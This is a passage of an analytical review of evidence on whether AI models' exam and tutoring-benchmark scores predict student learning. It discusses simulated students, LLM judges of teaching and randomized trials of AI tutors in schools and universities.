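Acquaye and colleagues found that models that were weaker at mathematics made better simulated students. Gemma 2 9B solved 72 percent of the questions itself, and its simulated classes matched real results better than those of Qwen2.5-32B, which solved 93 percent. But weakness alone can't explain this, because models of similar ability also differed. Llama 3 8B solved 81 percent and Gemma 3 27B solved 83 percent, yet their correlations with real results in grade 8 were 0.44 and 0.72. The Gemma models' training may matter as much as their ability.

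Zhou and colleagues got good results from strong models by specifying more precisely what each simulated student couldn't do. They took 15 fraction-subtraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered and divided the topic into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. They gave each simulated student a list of the skills it had and lacked, which allows 32 profiles. Without profiles, the problem difficulties calculated from the answers of Gemini 3.0 Flash in thinking mode had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the difficulties for the real students. The correlation rose to 0.86 with randomly assigned profiles and to 0.90 with profiles in the same proportions as among the real students.

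Weakness limited Qwen 3.5 27B in this task. Even when the prompt gave the simulated student all five skills, the model reached only about the level of an average real student. A model can leave out a skill it has when the prompt names that skill, but it can't add one it lacks.

The studies disagree mainly because they gave the models different information and asked for different things. The description "a weak student" doesn't specify which mistakes to make, so a model optimized for correct answers keeps answering correctly. A description of a NAEP level is more specific, and a list of missing skills nearly determines which fraction problems the student will fail. Counting successes among hundreds of simulated students also produces a finer estimate than a single rating. The subject matters as well, since nobody could reduce a medical licensing exam to five skills. Zhou and colleagues used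 only 15 problems on one topic, so their result shows what is possible under good conditions, not what to expect across a curriculum.

Even the simulated classes were poor at predicting which mistakes students make. In Acquaye and colleagues' study, the most common wrong answer in the simulated class was also the most common among real students for only 31 to 47 percent of questions. Picking one of the wrong options at random would match on a quarter to a third of them. A developer could use such a class to sort new exercises by difficulty before any student sees them, but would still need real students' work to find out which misconceptions the hints should address. (Developers also use simulated students to test tutors, which raises problems of its own.)

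### Does a tutor use what it is told about the student?

A tutor in conversation has better evidence than any estimate for a whole class, because it can see the student's work. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) removed some of this evidence to test whether models respond to it. If a reply depends on the student's mistake, deleting the mistake from the prompt should change the reply.

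Borchers and Shou used 75 short scenes of parents helping their children, taken from a study of Lynnette, an intelligent tutoring system for linear equations. The models had to suggest what the parent could say. The full prompt contained the equation, the conversation so far and five kinds of information from Lynnette: the student's correct steps, the student's incorrect steps, the suggested next step, the skills involved and any hints the student had seen. Borchers and Shou also made five other versions of each prompt, each leaving out a different kind of information. The three models each answered all six prompts for every scene, giving 1,350 replies.

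To measure change, they converted each reply into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. They calculated the average distance between the replies with and without a given piece of information, then shuffled the replies, paired them at random and recalculated the average. They repeated this 1,000 times and counted a change as real if the original distance was larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

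Only one of the 15 tests was significant. Llama 3 70B's replies changed when the researchers removed the student's incorrect steps (p = 0.035). GPT-4o's replies did not change significantly whatever the researchers removed. The one significant result could be due to chance, since 15 independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive more than half the time.

Borchers and Shou conclude that the models hardly adapted to the student, but their test could easily miss adaptation. Most of the shuffled pairs consist of replies to two different scenes, so deleting the student's mistake counted as a change only if it altered the reply more than switching to another scene usually would. In 12 of the 15 tests, the replies with and without the information were more similar than the shuffled pairs were on average, as one would expect of a tutor that adjusts its replies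 modestly. The models could also easily recover some of the deleted information, because the next step can be worked out from the equation and the conversation sometimes mentioned the mistake.

In the study, a program trained to recognize good tutoring approved 68 percent of the responses to errors from Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, compared with 55 percent of GPT-4o's and 47 percent of Llama 3 70B's, although the margins of error were more than ten points. Llama 3 8B often gave replies that would suit any student. For a child stuck on 4x − 2 = 6, it suggested "Tell me what you think you should do next to solve for x." GPT-4o's suggestion mentioned canceling the constant, the step the child was stuck on. A scoring program that gives open questions high scores can rate a generic reply above one that fits the student.

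These models date from 2024, and newer ones may use such information better. A school can check with a simpler version of the experiment, showing a tutor 3(x + 4) = 21 twice, each time with a different wrong attempt. One attempt could multiply only the x by 3, and the other could distribute correctly but then add 12 instead of subtracting it. If the tutor's first question is the same both times, it is probably not using the student's work.

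The evidence about a student also builds up over months, and much of it is irrelevant to the problem at hand. LongTutor, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether models can use a long record. *RegulaTutor* (2026), which uses LongTutor to evaluate a tutoring system, reports that each learner's history has 199 entries and that people annotated the 1,000 cases in this part of the benchmark. The model has to find the relevant entries, diagnose the learner's difficulty and then teach. Scoring these steps separately helps a developer see what to fix. If a student forgot to distribute in three old exercises, a tutor that never finds those exercises needs better search, while one that finds them and still explains subtraction needs better diagnosis.

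The benchmark EduClaw-Bench simulates 30 days of tutoring with artificial learners based on real students' records. Edtech Insiders reports that almost no combination of model and agent software, including those using GPT-5.5, kept up strong tutoring for the full period. The systems had to remember the learner's progress, space out practice and keep to a strategy, which an exam of separate questions doesn't test.

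Some developers now have the tutor keep an explicit record of the learner, as intelligent tutoring systems do. *ScaffoldLM*, the system in *Planning-Guided Tutoring with Assessment-Driven Memory for Pedagogical LLM Tutors* (2026), first turns a problem's solution into a teaching plan. After each reply from the student, it estimates what the student understands, checks whether the student has completed the current step and chooses what to do next. It stores these estimates along with the conversation. *ScaffoldLM* scored substantially higher than strong competing systems on mathematics tutoring benchmarks. The estimates still come from a language model, so a misjudged step can mislead the tutor for the rest of the session, but a teacher could inspect and correct the stored estimates.

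## Do scores on tutoring benchmarks show that students learn?

Tutoring benchmarks are much closer to a tutor's work than exams are. But a school that picks a tutor by its TutorBench score is still predicting that students will learn more from the tutor with the higher score. Supporting that prediction, like one based on exam scores, requires comparing the scores with what students learn.

Adak and colleagues sorted the 88 studies in their survey by the strongest evidence about learners each offers. Their evidence ladder has five levels, illustrated here with the student who wrote 3x + 4 = 21.

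| Level | Evidence | Example | Studies with this as their strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A component or a single response works | A program detects the error in distribution | 12 |
| 2 | The teaching is of good quality | Teachers or an LLM judge approve of the tutor's hint | 49 |
| 3 | The help affects the task or the conversation | The student corrects the equation after the hint | 17 |
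| 4 | Real learners make measured gains | The student does better than before on a test without the tutor | 9 |
| 5 | The learning lasts or transfers | The student still distributes correctly a month later, or does so in a new kind of problem | 1 |

Ten studies measured human learning, and only one of them reached the top level. Adak and colleagues warn against reading these counts as failure rates, because many of the studies had other aims. A paper on estimating what a student knows, for example, may not claim that anyone learned more. The ladder also ranks studies by what they claim rather than how well they were done, so a careful study at level 2 can be better research than a careless one at level 4. A fairer comparison counts only the 34 studies that reported some consequence for the learner or the task, and ten of those, still fewer than a third, measured learning.

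MathTutorBench is at level 2. Like most tutoring benchmarks, it involves no real students, and software does the marking. Benchmark makers use language models in place of people, both to judge the teaching and to play the students.

### Can a language model recognize good teaching?

*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) introduces MRBench, a benchmark built from 192 mathematics conversations that break off just after a student makes a mistake or shows confusion. Seven language models wrote the tutor's next reply. Annotators rated these replies and those of human tutors, 1,596 in all, on eight points. Four of these also appear in the comparison of models with expert tutors: identifying the mistake, locating it, giving guidance and making the next step clear. The other four are whether the reply gives away the answer, follows logically from what the student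 said, has an encouraging tone and sounds natural.

Separate ratings showed that GPT-4 clearly identified the mistake in 94 percent of its replies but gave away the answer in 47 percent, which a single score would not have shown.

People can apply this scheme fairly consistently. In a trial on eight conversations, four annotators reached a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Maurya and colleagues then had Prometheus 2, a language model trained to evaluate model output, rate the same replies. Its ratings correlated poorly with the annotators' ratings. The correlation was often negative, and in those cases the model tended to give higher ratings to replies that people rated lower. Agreement might have been better with a stronger model or a better prompt.

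*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which over 50 teams tried to build better judges. The teams received 2,476 tutor replies that people had rated "yes," "to some extent" or "no" on each of the four points about the mistake, and had to predict the ratings of 1,547 new replies. The main measure was the average of a system's F1 scores on the three ratings, so rare ratings counted as much as common ones. The table gives the best result from any team on each measure.

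| Does the reply … | Best F1 | Best accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting the most common rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| identify the mistake? | 0.72 | 88% | 74% |
| locate the mistake? | 0.60 | 77% | 58% |
| offer guidance? | 0.58 | 71% | 53% |
| make the next step clear? | 0.71 | 76% | 49% |

The systems were worst at judging guidance, which is arguably the most important part of a tutor's job. They did much better when the organizers merged "yes" with "to some extent," with the best F1 scores ranging from 0.79 for guidance to 0.92 for identifying the mistake. So the systems could usually tell a useless reply from the rest, but they had trouble telling a middling reply from a good one, which is what a leaderboard of strong models depends on.

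Across all the entries, the predictions disagreed with the human ratings for 42 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 37 percent of the expert tutors' replies, but for only 20 percent of GPT-4's. Such uneven errors may put the tutors in the wrong order, whereas random errors that are equally frequent for every tutor make the ranking less precise.

Some of these errors may be faults in the human ratings. In the conversation the teams found hardest, seven people share 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies, and each person is to get "the same number of each dessert." The student correctly works out 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies per person, but doubts the answer because the three numbers differ. Llama 3.1 405B explained that the numbers don't have to match and that the student's second solution was correct. The annotators rated this reply "no" on all four points, although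 it arguably clears up the misreading.

Newer judges still give conflicting scores. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) scored several tutors' replies with both GPT-5 and LoMTL, a small model trained to rate the same four points. GPT-5 rated the next step clear in 76 percent of its own replies, while LoMTL rated it clear in 20 percent of them. The researchers read GPT-5's replies and saw that many gave the full solution, which left the student little to do. For another tutor, TutorRL-7B, LoMTL rated 81 percent of the replies as identifying the mistake, while GPT-5 rated 28 percent that way.

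The choice of judge affected which tutor won. GPT-5 usually ranked its own replies above those of an 8-billion-parameter model that Petukhova and colleagues had trained for tutoring, while LoMTL more often preferred the small model. Human annotators preferred the small model in 54 percent of comparisons. The kappa for agreement with the annotators was 0.44 for GPT-5 and 0.52 for LoMTL. The annotators' agreement with one another was only 0.55, so LoMTL came close to the human level, but people often disagree about which of two replies is better.

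TutorBench's pass-or-fail criteria should make its judge agree with people more often, because it is easier to decide whether a reply reveals that x = 3 than whether its guidance is helpful. But even a judge that always agreed with expert teachers would provide only level 2 evidence, because it would predict what teachers think of a reply, and teachers can be wrong about what helps.

### How a simulated student flatters a tutor

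To measure how a tutor's reply affects a student, a benchmark needs a student to receive it. EduAgentBench uses simulated students. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how closely such students resemble real ones, using online chats between tutors and middle-school students working on mathematics problems. The researchers gave the simulator a chat up to some point, had it write the student's next message, and compared that message with the one the student actually wrote.

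When told only to behave like a student, GPT-4.1 gave correct answers too often. It reproduced only 2 percent of the real students' errors, and only 19 percent when it had a summary of how the student behaved in that same chat. Its style didn't match the students' either. Real students wrote about four words per message, while GPT-4.1 wrote about eleven even after seeing an example chat, and the prompted models used tidy grammar and punctuation.

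Small models trained on real chats were much closer to the students in style and in the kinds of messages they sent. But they reproduced at most 8 percent of the errors, and they wrote in much the same way whichever student they were playing.

The error figures make the simulators look somewhat worse than they are, because a mistake that differs from the real student's counts as a miss even if it is equally plausible, and nobody knows how predictable a real student's next message is. The simulators also answer correctly too often, which is harder to explain this way and matters more for testing tutors.

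Suppose that 60 percent of real students with the distribution error correct it after a good hint from one tutor, and 30 percent correct it after a vague hint from another. A simulated student that already knows the algebra might correct the error 95 percent of the time after the good hint and 90 percent after the vague one. Both tutors would then look excellent, and the measured difference between them would be 5 percentage points instead of 30.

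Adak and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. The simulated student may express confusion and then drop it at the first hint, because it never lacked the knowledge. It may have access to the answer. If its prompt describes a type of learner, it may follow the description so closely that a tutor which adapts to that type looks better than it is. If models from the same family play the student and judge the conversation, they may reward habits they share. Training a tutor on simulated students makes the problem worse, because the tutor learns to do whatever works on them.

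Acquaye and colleagues showed that simulated classes can predict quite well which exam questions students find hard. To do this, simulated students only need to fail each question about as often as real students do. To test a tutor, they also need to change realistically after a hint, and predicting question difficulty is no evidence that they can.

### Slides tested on a learner

Researchers can avoid feigned ignorance by teaching a model material that is new to it. *SLATE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 90 puzzles from linguistics olympiads, mostly about languages that hardly appear online. Ten language models each made a set of teaching slides for every puzzle. The learner in the main experiment was another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which can read images. It answered each puzzle's questions, read the slides, answered the same questions again and then tried new ones.

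The learner scored 23.8 percent before it saw any slides. Claude Opus 4.7's slides raised its score by 5.5 points. Slides from four of the ten models lowered its score, including Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which lowered it by 2.5 points.

Three language models had also judged the slides, so SLATE can test whether judged quality predicts learning. The judges' marks for pedagogical design had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the learner's gain, compared with 0.38 for their content marks. GPT-5.4's slides had the highest content marks but ranked fourth in gain.

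This is encouraging for tutoring benchmarks, but Wu and colleagues call the correlations suggestive because they are based on only ten slide-making systems. Two of the ten, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had by far the lowest marks for design. Without them, the correlation for design drops from 0.72 to 0.48, which is not significant with eight systems. As in the BEA contest, the judges seem better at spotting poor teaching than at ranking the rest. All three judges were also among the ten systems, so some of the slides they marked were their own.

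The near-transfer questions are meant to test whether the learner can apply a rule to new words, but some could be answered from memory. The largest gain on any puzzle, from 4 to 72 percent, came from Claude Opus 4.7's slides on compound words in Wik-Mungkan. The outline the slide makers received for this puzzle includes the words for "happy" and "sad," and the two near-transfer questions ask what those words mean, so the learner could have answered them by remembering a slide.

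Wu and colleagues also ran a pilot with 30 linguistics undergraduates at a Chinese university. Each student studied one model's slides on three puzzles, with ten students per model. The students gained 15.6 points with Claude Opus 4.7's slides and 11.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.6's, and lost 2.7 with Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The results with the model learner had put the three models in the same order. Wu and colleagues call this perfect agreement, but two rankings of three models match by chance one time in six.

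In the pilot, nine of the ten students who used Gemini's slides did no better after studying them than before, while all twenty students in the other groups improved. The judges' marks for design and for content both put the three models in the same order as the students' results, so the pilot can't show which kind of mark predicts learning better. The students took the second test straight after studying, so we don't know how much they remembered a week later.

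### Direct help and later exam scores

*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the chats of 203 students in an introductory AI course at an American university. The students could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini for their programming assignments but not in the three exams. The chatbot's only instruction was to be a helpful assistant.

The researchers used a language model to rate 14,637 of the chatbot's replies on a five-level scale they call scaffolding level, where a higher level means more direct help and the top level is a complete solution. The chatbot solved the task in 55 percent of these replies and explained how to do it in another 40 percent. It asked the student to think or try in 2 percent and gave a hint in 0.3 percent.

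After the chatbot gave a complete solution, students most often asked it to write something else, but after an explanation they most often asked a question about a concept.

However, the level of help added almost nothing to predictions of exam scores. Students' earlier marks and the kinds of messages they sent explained between 12 and 30 percent of the variance in scores, depending on the exam. Adding the average level of help each student received raised this by 2.1 percentage points for the first exam and by about 1 point for each of the other two. None of these increases was statistically significant. More direct help was associated with slightly higher scores on the first two exams and slightly lower scores on the third.

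Lee and colleagues say their results don't imply that hints and solutions work equally well. They are right, mainly because hardly any students in the course received hints. The analysis compares students who received many solutions with students who received somewhat fewer.

Suppose that moving one level down the scale raised exam scores by 5 points, which would be a large effect, but that students' average levels had an SD of only 0.2. Differences in help would then produce an SD of just 1 point in exam scores. If the scores have an SD of 15 points, differences in help would account for less than half a percent of the variance, and a study of this size would almost certainly not detect the effect.

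The language model that rated the replies agreed with human raters on only about 75 percent of them, and most of its errors came from confusing explanations with solutions, the two levels that make up nearly all the data. Random errors of this kind make a real relationship look weaker. The sample of 147 students was also small. Even if the true effect on the first exam were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time.

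Finally, the students chose what to ask for. A student who is lost may ask for a whole program, and so may a strong student in a hurry. The researchers adjusted for earlier marks and the kinds of message students sent. But students get solutions by asking for code, so this adjustment may remove part of the effect the researchers were looking for. An experimenter could avoid this problem by randomly assigning students to a tutor that gives hints or to one that gives solutions. The two groups would then also differ widely in the help they received.

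## Do students learn more from tutors built on high-scoring models?

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of this kind in Turkey. About 1,000 high-school students practiced mathematics in four 90-minute sessions over a semester and took exams without AI. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work, describes the three groups. One practiced with GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which used teachers' guidance and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

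GPT Base and GPT Tutor both ran on GPT-4, so they would have received the same score on an exam benchmark. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students without AI, and those with GPT Tutor solved 127 percent more. But when the AI was taken away, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the students who had never had it. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss but didn't produce a gain.

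A model's exam score therefore isn't enough to predict whether students will learn from it, because both groups used the same model, but one had a large loss and the other had little or none. The score could still matter, since a model that was worse at mathematics might have done more harm as GPT Base by giving wrong answers, or might have made GPT Tutor's hints useless. To find out, researchers would have to keep the design the same and change the model.

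### One model in several designs

The Turkish trial is among the 52 causal papers that Walker, Fesler and colleagues review in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, November 2026). These studies either assigned people to groups at random or used a carefully chosen comparison group. Forty-two of the papers are about tools for students.

In several of the trials, every AI group used the same model and the researchers varied something else. The table shows six of them.

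| Students | Model | What the researchers varied | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 in Turkish high schools | GPT-4 | Plain chatbot, or hints with teachers' guidance | Hints better |
| 199 in US colleges | GPT-5 | Answer and explanation at once, or encouragement and hints first | Immediate answer better |
| 334 in German universities | GPT-4 | AI available throughout, or only after ten minutes | Available throughout better |
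| 770 in Taiwanese high schools | GPT-4o | Practice problems chosen for each student, or in a fixed order | Chosen problems better |
| 241 in German schools, grades 7 to 9 | GPT-4o | Ordinary chat, or added prompts about motivation or study strategies | No significant difference |
| 90 in a US programming course | GPT-4o | Hints offered by the tutor, or only on request | No significant difference |

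The first two rows seem to contradict each other. In the American trial, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that students learned more when GPT-5 gave them the answer with an explanation than when it made them work through hints first. Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of the help explains the difference. Teachers supplied the guidance behind GPT Tutor, whereas GPT-5 wrote its own hints and eventually revealed the answer. The American students also received answers as feedback on a task, rather than being able to ask for them before trying.

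TutorBench takes points off when a tutor reveals an answer. That rule would have ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base, as the Turkish exams did, but it could have favored the worse of Cao and colleagues' two designs.

The Taiwanese trial varied the order of practice problems, which exam benchmarks don't measure. Chung and colleagues (2026) taught a five-month Python course in which every student had the same GPT-4o tutor. Half the students worked through the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the others, the software chose the next problem based on each student's behavior. The Hechinger Report explains that the aim was to avoid problems easy enough to bore students or hard enough to frustrate them.

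The students with chosen problems scored 0.15 SD higher on a final certification exam taken without AI. That gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. Beginners and students at less selective schools gained the most. The students with chosen problems seem to have been more engaged, which may explain the gain better than the number or difficulty of the problems they solved.

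None of these six trials changed the model, but the results ranged from clear harm to modest benefit. Someone who knew only that a tutor used GPT-4o and how well GPT-4o does on exams could not have predicted which of the two Taiwanese groups would learn more.

### Trials in which students gained

The most striking positive result comes from Kestin and colleagues' trial with 194 undergraduates in a Harvard physics course, which Hendrick (2025) describes in *The emerging evidence on AI tutoring*. The trial compared a carefully designed tutor based on GPT-4 with active learning, in which students spend class time working on problems instead of listening to a lecture. The median gain with the tutor was more than twice the gain in class. Active learning is a demanding comparison because it usually beats lectures by a wide margin.

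However, KQED reports that the researchers scheduled the "at-home" sessions and supervised them over Zoom, and it questions whether even motivated Harvard students would keep using such a tutor unprompted. Kestin also saw promising signs when students used the tutor for homework, but only on basic problems. The Stanford review's tables do not include this trial. The reviewers draw mainly on preprints and warn that they may miss journal articles.

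Google and the British tutoring company Eedi tested LearnLM, the education model that did well on MathTutorBench. For seven weeks, 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools received mathematics tutoring by chat from LearnLM or from human tutors. The students tutored by LearnLM did at least as well as those tutored by humans, and did better when they moved on to new topics.

An expert tutor reviewed every LearnLM message before the student saw it, so the result reflects both the model and its supervisor. That result is consistent with LearnLM's good benchmark scores. But the trial didn't test a rival model, so it can't show that a model with lower scores would have done worse under the same supervisor.

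A larger trial in Sierra Leone used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in half of the mathematics lessons of 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8. After eight weeks, they were 0.258 SD ahead of students who had only ordinary lessons, enough to move a median student to about the 60th percentile. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more. The AI lessons also had a new format, in which students worked in pairs toward objectives set by their teacher and then discussed the work as a class, so some of the gain may come from the pair work and discussion.

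General chatbots can help too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it under supervision. Those with AI knew more about the topic both immediately afterwards and a week later. When they later wrote without AI, their writing was better in style, clarity and relevance, but not in overall quality.

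These results show that students can learn from a tutor built on a model that does well on exams. None of the four trials included a second model for comparison, so we can't tell whether the exam score was the reason.

### When students hardly use the tutor

Khanmigo is the AI tutor in Khan Academy, a website with lessons and practice problems. It coaches students without giving them answers, but they have to ask for help. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, randomly assigning students to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial mathematics sessions.

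These students gained 1.3 more national percentile ranks per term than the comparison group, or 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. While 96 percent of them tried Khanmigo at least once, the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in only 17 percent of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt.

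Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that the AI added nothing to Khan Academy practice, which is a firmer conclusion than the trial supports. According to Chalkbeat, the comparison students used other digital mathematics programs and had small-group lessons with a teacher, so the trial measures the combined effect of Khan Academy and Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low note that the combined gain is similar to what students get from Khan Academy without AI. This suggests that Khanmigo added little, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

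Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, prefers a larger number. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan emphasizes the estimate of 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. Estimates like this usually come from a simple division:

effect of participating = effect of being assigned / difference in participation

If assignment to the program raises scores by 0.07 SD, and assigned students do on average half of a full year's active practice, then a full year of practice raises scores by 0.07 / 0.5 = 0.14 SD. This assumes that assignment helps students only through active practice. Even if that is right, 0.14 SD is the effect of practicing on Khan Academy with Khanmigo available, and can't be attributed to conversations with Khanmigo, which students rarely had.

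*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment that isolated the effect of the AI among 6,997 middle-school students at 20 American schools. All of them practiced mathematics on the same platform, but only some had an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. The researchers also randomly chose which students could move on freely and which first had to get three questions right in a row.

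In this experiment, talking with the AI tutor took time away from practice, so students completed fewer questions, and it did not improve their overall results on a later test. When students had to answer three questions in a row correctly, those with the AI did better on one item they had practiced, but not on the broader measure of learning. This requirement may have given them a reason to read the explanations, since they could no longer just move on.

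Younger students may need even more encouragement. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. Nearly half of the children who were supposed to use it on their own never did, despite having time set aside. The others averaged two to five minutes a week. Children who had a human tutor beside them to keep them engaged, but not to teach, used it for one to four minutes more.

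### The trial at the University of Maryland

The most alarming result comes from *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, in which Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in the fall of 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would add an AI study assistant to the course website. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew its answers from materials the instructor had selected.

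In sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant finished with grades 0.37 SD lower. Across all courses the estimated loss was 0.29 SD, but it was significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than usual. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to college as for other students. Students with access also participated less in online quizzes, discussions and assignments, by 0.90 SD in sections of the same course.

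Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the assistant can hardly have caused this, because so few students used it. Only about 15 percent of those with access tried it, and around 40 percent of those who did had only one session. Most use was in one or two science and mathematics courses. The assistant also seldom acted as a tutor, since it gave direct answers by default and only two instructors had it set to guide students instead by the end of the term.

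A rough calculation supports Bartanen. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, an average loss of 0.29 SD across everyone with access would require an average loss of 0.29 / 0.15, or about 1.9 SD, among users. That would drop an average student to about the third percentile, in many cases after one session. Usage may have been higher in the sections that produced the 0.37 SD estimate, but it would have to be many times higher to make that estimate believable.

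If the loss is real, it must have affected students who never opened the assistant. Perhaps an official AI tool on the course website made them feel freer to use other chatbots. The loss could also be due to chance. The trial has thousands of students but only 15 instructors in each group, and instructors differ in how strictly they grade and how many online activities they set. A few strict graders in one group could move its average considerably.

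The trial provides very little evidence about how well GPT-4o teaches, because about 85 percent of the students with access never exchanged a message with it. Of the requests students made, about 74 percent were for information, explanations or solutions, 11 percent were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on the student's own work.

Liu released another study the same month, with the opposite result. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes how 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, got access to Goblins, a website where an AI tutor helps with math problems by text, voice and virtual whiteboard. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But nobody assigned students to use it more or less, so more motivated students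 may simply have practiced more.

The usage figures are more informative. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week, but only 6 percent met the more common standard of half an hour of use a week. Their teachers chose the problems, and the students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher, which Liu suspects made them want to use the tutor.

Trials are safer to compare in standard deviations (SD) than in months of learning, because the conversion to months varies. Accelerate, which commissioned the Goblins study, equated 0.11 SD with three extra months of learning. At that rate, the 0.15 SD effect in Taiwan would be worth about four months, but Chung had equated it with six to nine, while admitting that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate."

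### How students use the AI

Walker and colleagues find that AI tends to help students more when they use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, though results are inconsistent for both uses. In a discrete mathematics course with 155 students, for instance, early access to an AI tutor improved homework scores but not exam scores. Programmers did better while using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but no better when they repeated the tasks without it a week later.

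The same split appears outside trials. *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12. After they started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent and they finished the work 30 percent faster, but their monthly exam scores fell by 20 percent within six months. Most of the decline came from students who had the AI do their homework for them. The study therefore doesn't show how AI tutors affect learning, though a tutor that gives answers on request encourages the same use.

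*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* reports an experiment in which a random two-thirds of 318 university students had access to GPT while they studied Python or game theory. Everyone then took an exam without it. Students who copied the chatbot's answers did little better than students who had no AI. Those who tried a problem first, or checked the chatbot's reply against their own reasoning, scored higher.

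Pardos and Bhandari expected AI tutors to be effective in subjects where a model scores highly on tests. The Python half of this experiment met that condition, since GPT-4o's answers to the assignments were almost all correct, but students who copied those answers still gained little from them. However, students chose how to use the chatbot, and those who knew more beforehand were more likely to try the assignments themselves first. Some of the gap in exam scores is therefore due to differences between the students rather than how they used the AI.

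Students' opinions are not much help in picking a tutor. In a trial in England with 344 students aged 14 and 15, those who took notes understood and remembered a text better than those who only used a chatbot, but students preferred the chatbot and thought it helped them more. Walker and colleagues found this mismatch in several trials.

The review's limits affect all of these findings. Most of the new student trials were in colleges and universities, and only five were in American schools. The follow-up tests that still found gains came three days to a week after the lesson, so nobody yet knows whether the gains last a school year.

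### What happens when the model changes

According to the review's tables, none of the 42 student papers randomly assigned students to different models within the same design, a comparison that bears directly on the use of exam scores. The review is the largest collection of causal evidence discussed here, but it would not have caught every trial.

The closest evidence is a pilot by Wu and colleagues, in which students' gains depended on which of three models had made their slides. So the choice of model can matter when the task stays the same. But slides don't respond to students as a tutor does, and three models are too few to show whether learning rises with exam scores.

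Fan, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, compared models used in different trials. They combined 132 results from 36 studies, in which university students with generative AI had outcomes about 0.50 SD better on average than students without it. Some of the studies used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and others used GPT-4, which scores much higher on exams. If exam ability mattered a great deal, the GPT-4 studies should have found larger effects.

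| Model | Results combined | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 0.46 SD | 0.31 to 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 30 | 0.33 SD | 0.16 to 0.50 |

The effect was smaller with GPT-4, the better model, than with GPT-3.5, although the difference was not significant. Based on the standard errors, the true difference could lie anywhere from about 0.35 SD in favor of GPT-3.5 to 0.10 SD in favor of GPT-4. Taken at face value, this range is consistent with a modest advantage for GPT-4 but not a large one.

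The comparison between the two sets of studies calls for some caution, because they differ in their courses, students and teaching methods as well as in the model. About two-thirds of all 132 results also come from students' ratings of themselves, often for outcomes such as motivation. A better model might raise scores on a mathematics test without making students feel more motivated.

Fan and colleagues tested whether seven features of the studies explained why some effects were larger. Only the teaching method was significant, and group work had the largest effect. This fits the trials in which the design mattered, but one significant result out of seven could be due to chance.

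A randomized trial of one tutor built on different models is feasible. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5 percent level, each group would need roughly

n = 15.7 / d²

students. For a difference of 0.1 SD, that is 1,570 per group, or 3,140 for two models. Adjusting for students' earlier test scores would reduce the number. The experiment at 20 American schools had more than twice as many students, so size is no obstacle. Two models would not be enough to show that learning rises with exam scores, though, because any two can differ in many ways besides their scores.

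Low usage makes such a trial harder and the choice of model less important. Suppose a better model would raise learning by 0.2 SD for students who consulted it in every session in which they made a mistake. If students consult it in only 17 percent of those sessions, as the median student did with Khanmigo, and the benefit shrinks in proportion, the gain is 0.034 SD. Detecting a gain that small would take more than 13,000 students per group. A school with such low usage would probably benefit more from getting students to use the tutor it already has than from switching to a model with a higher exam score.

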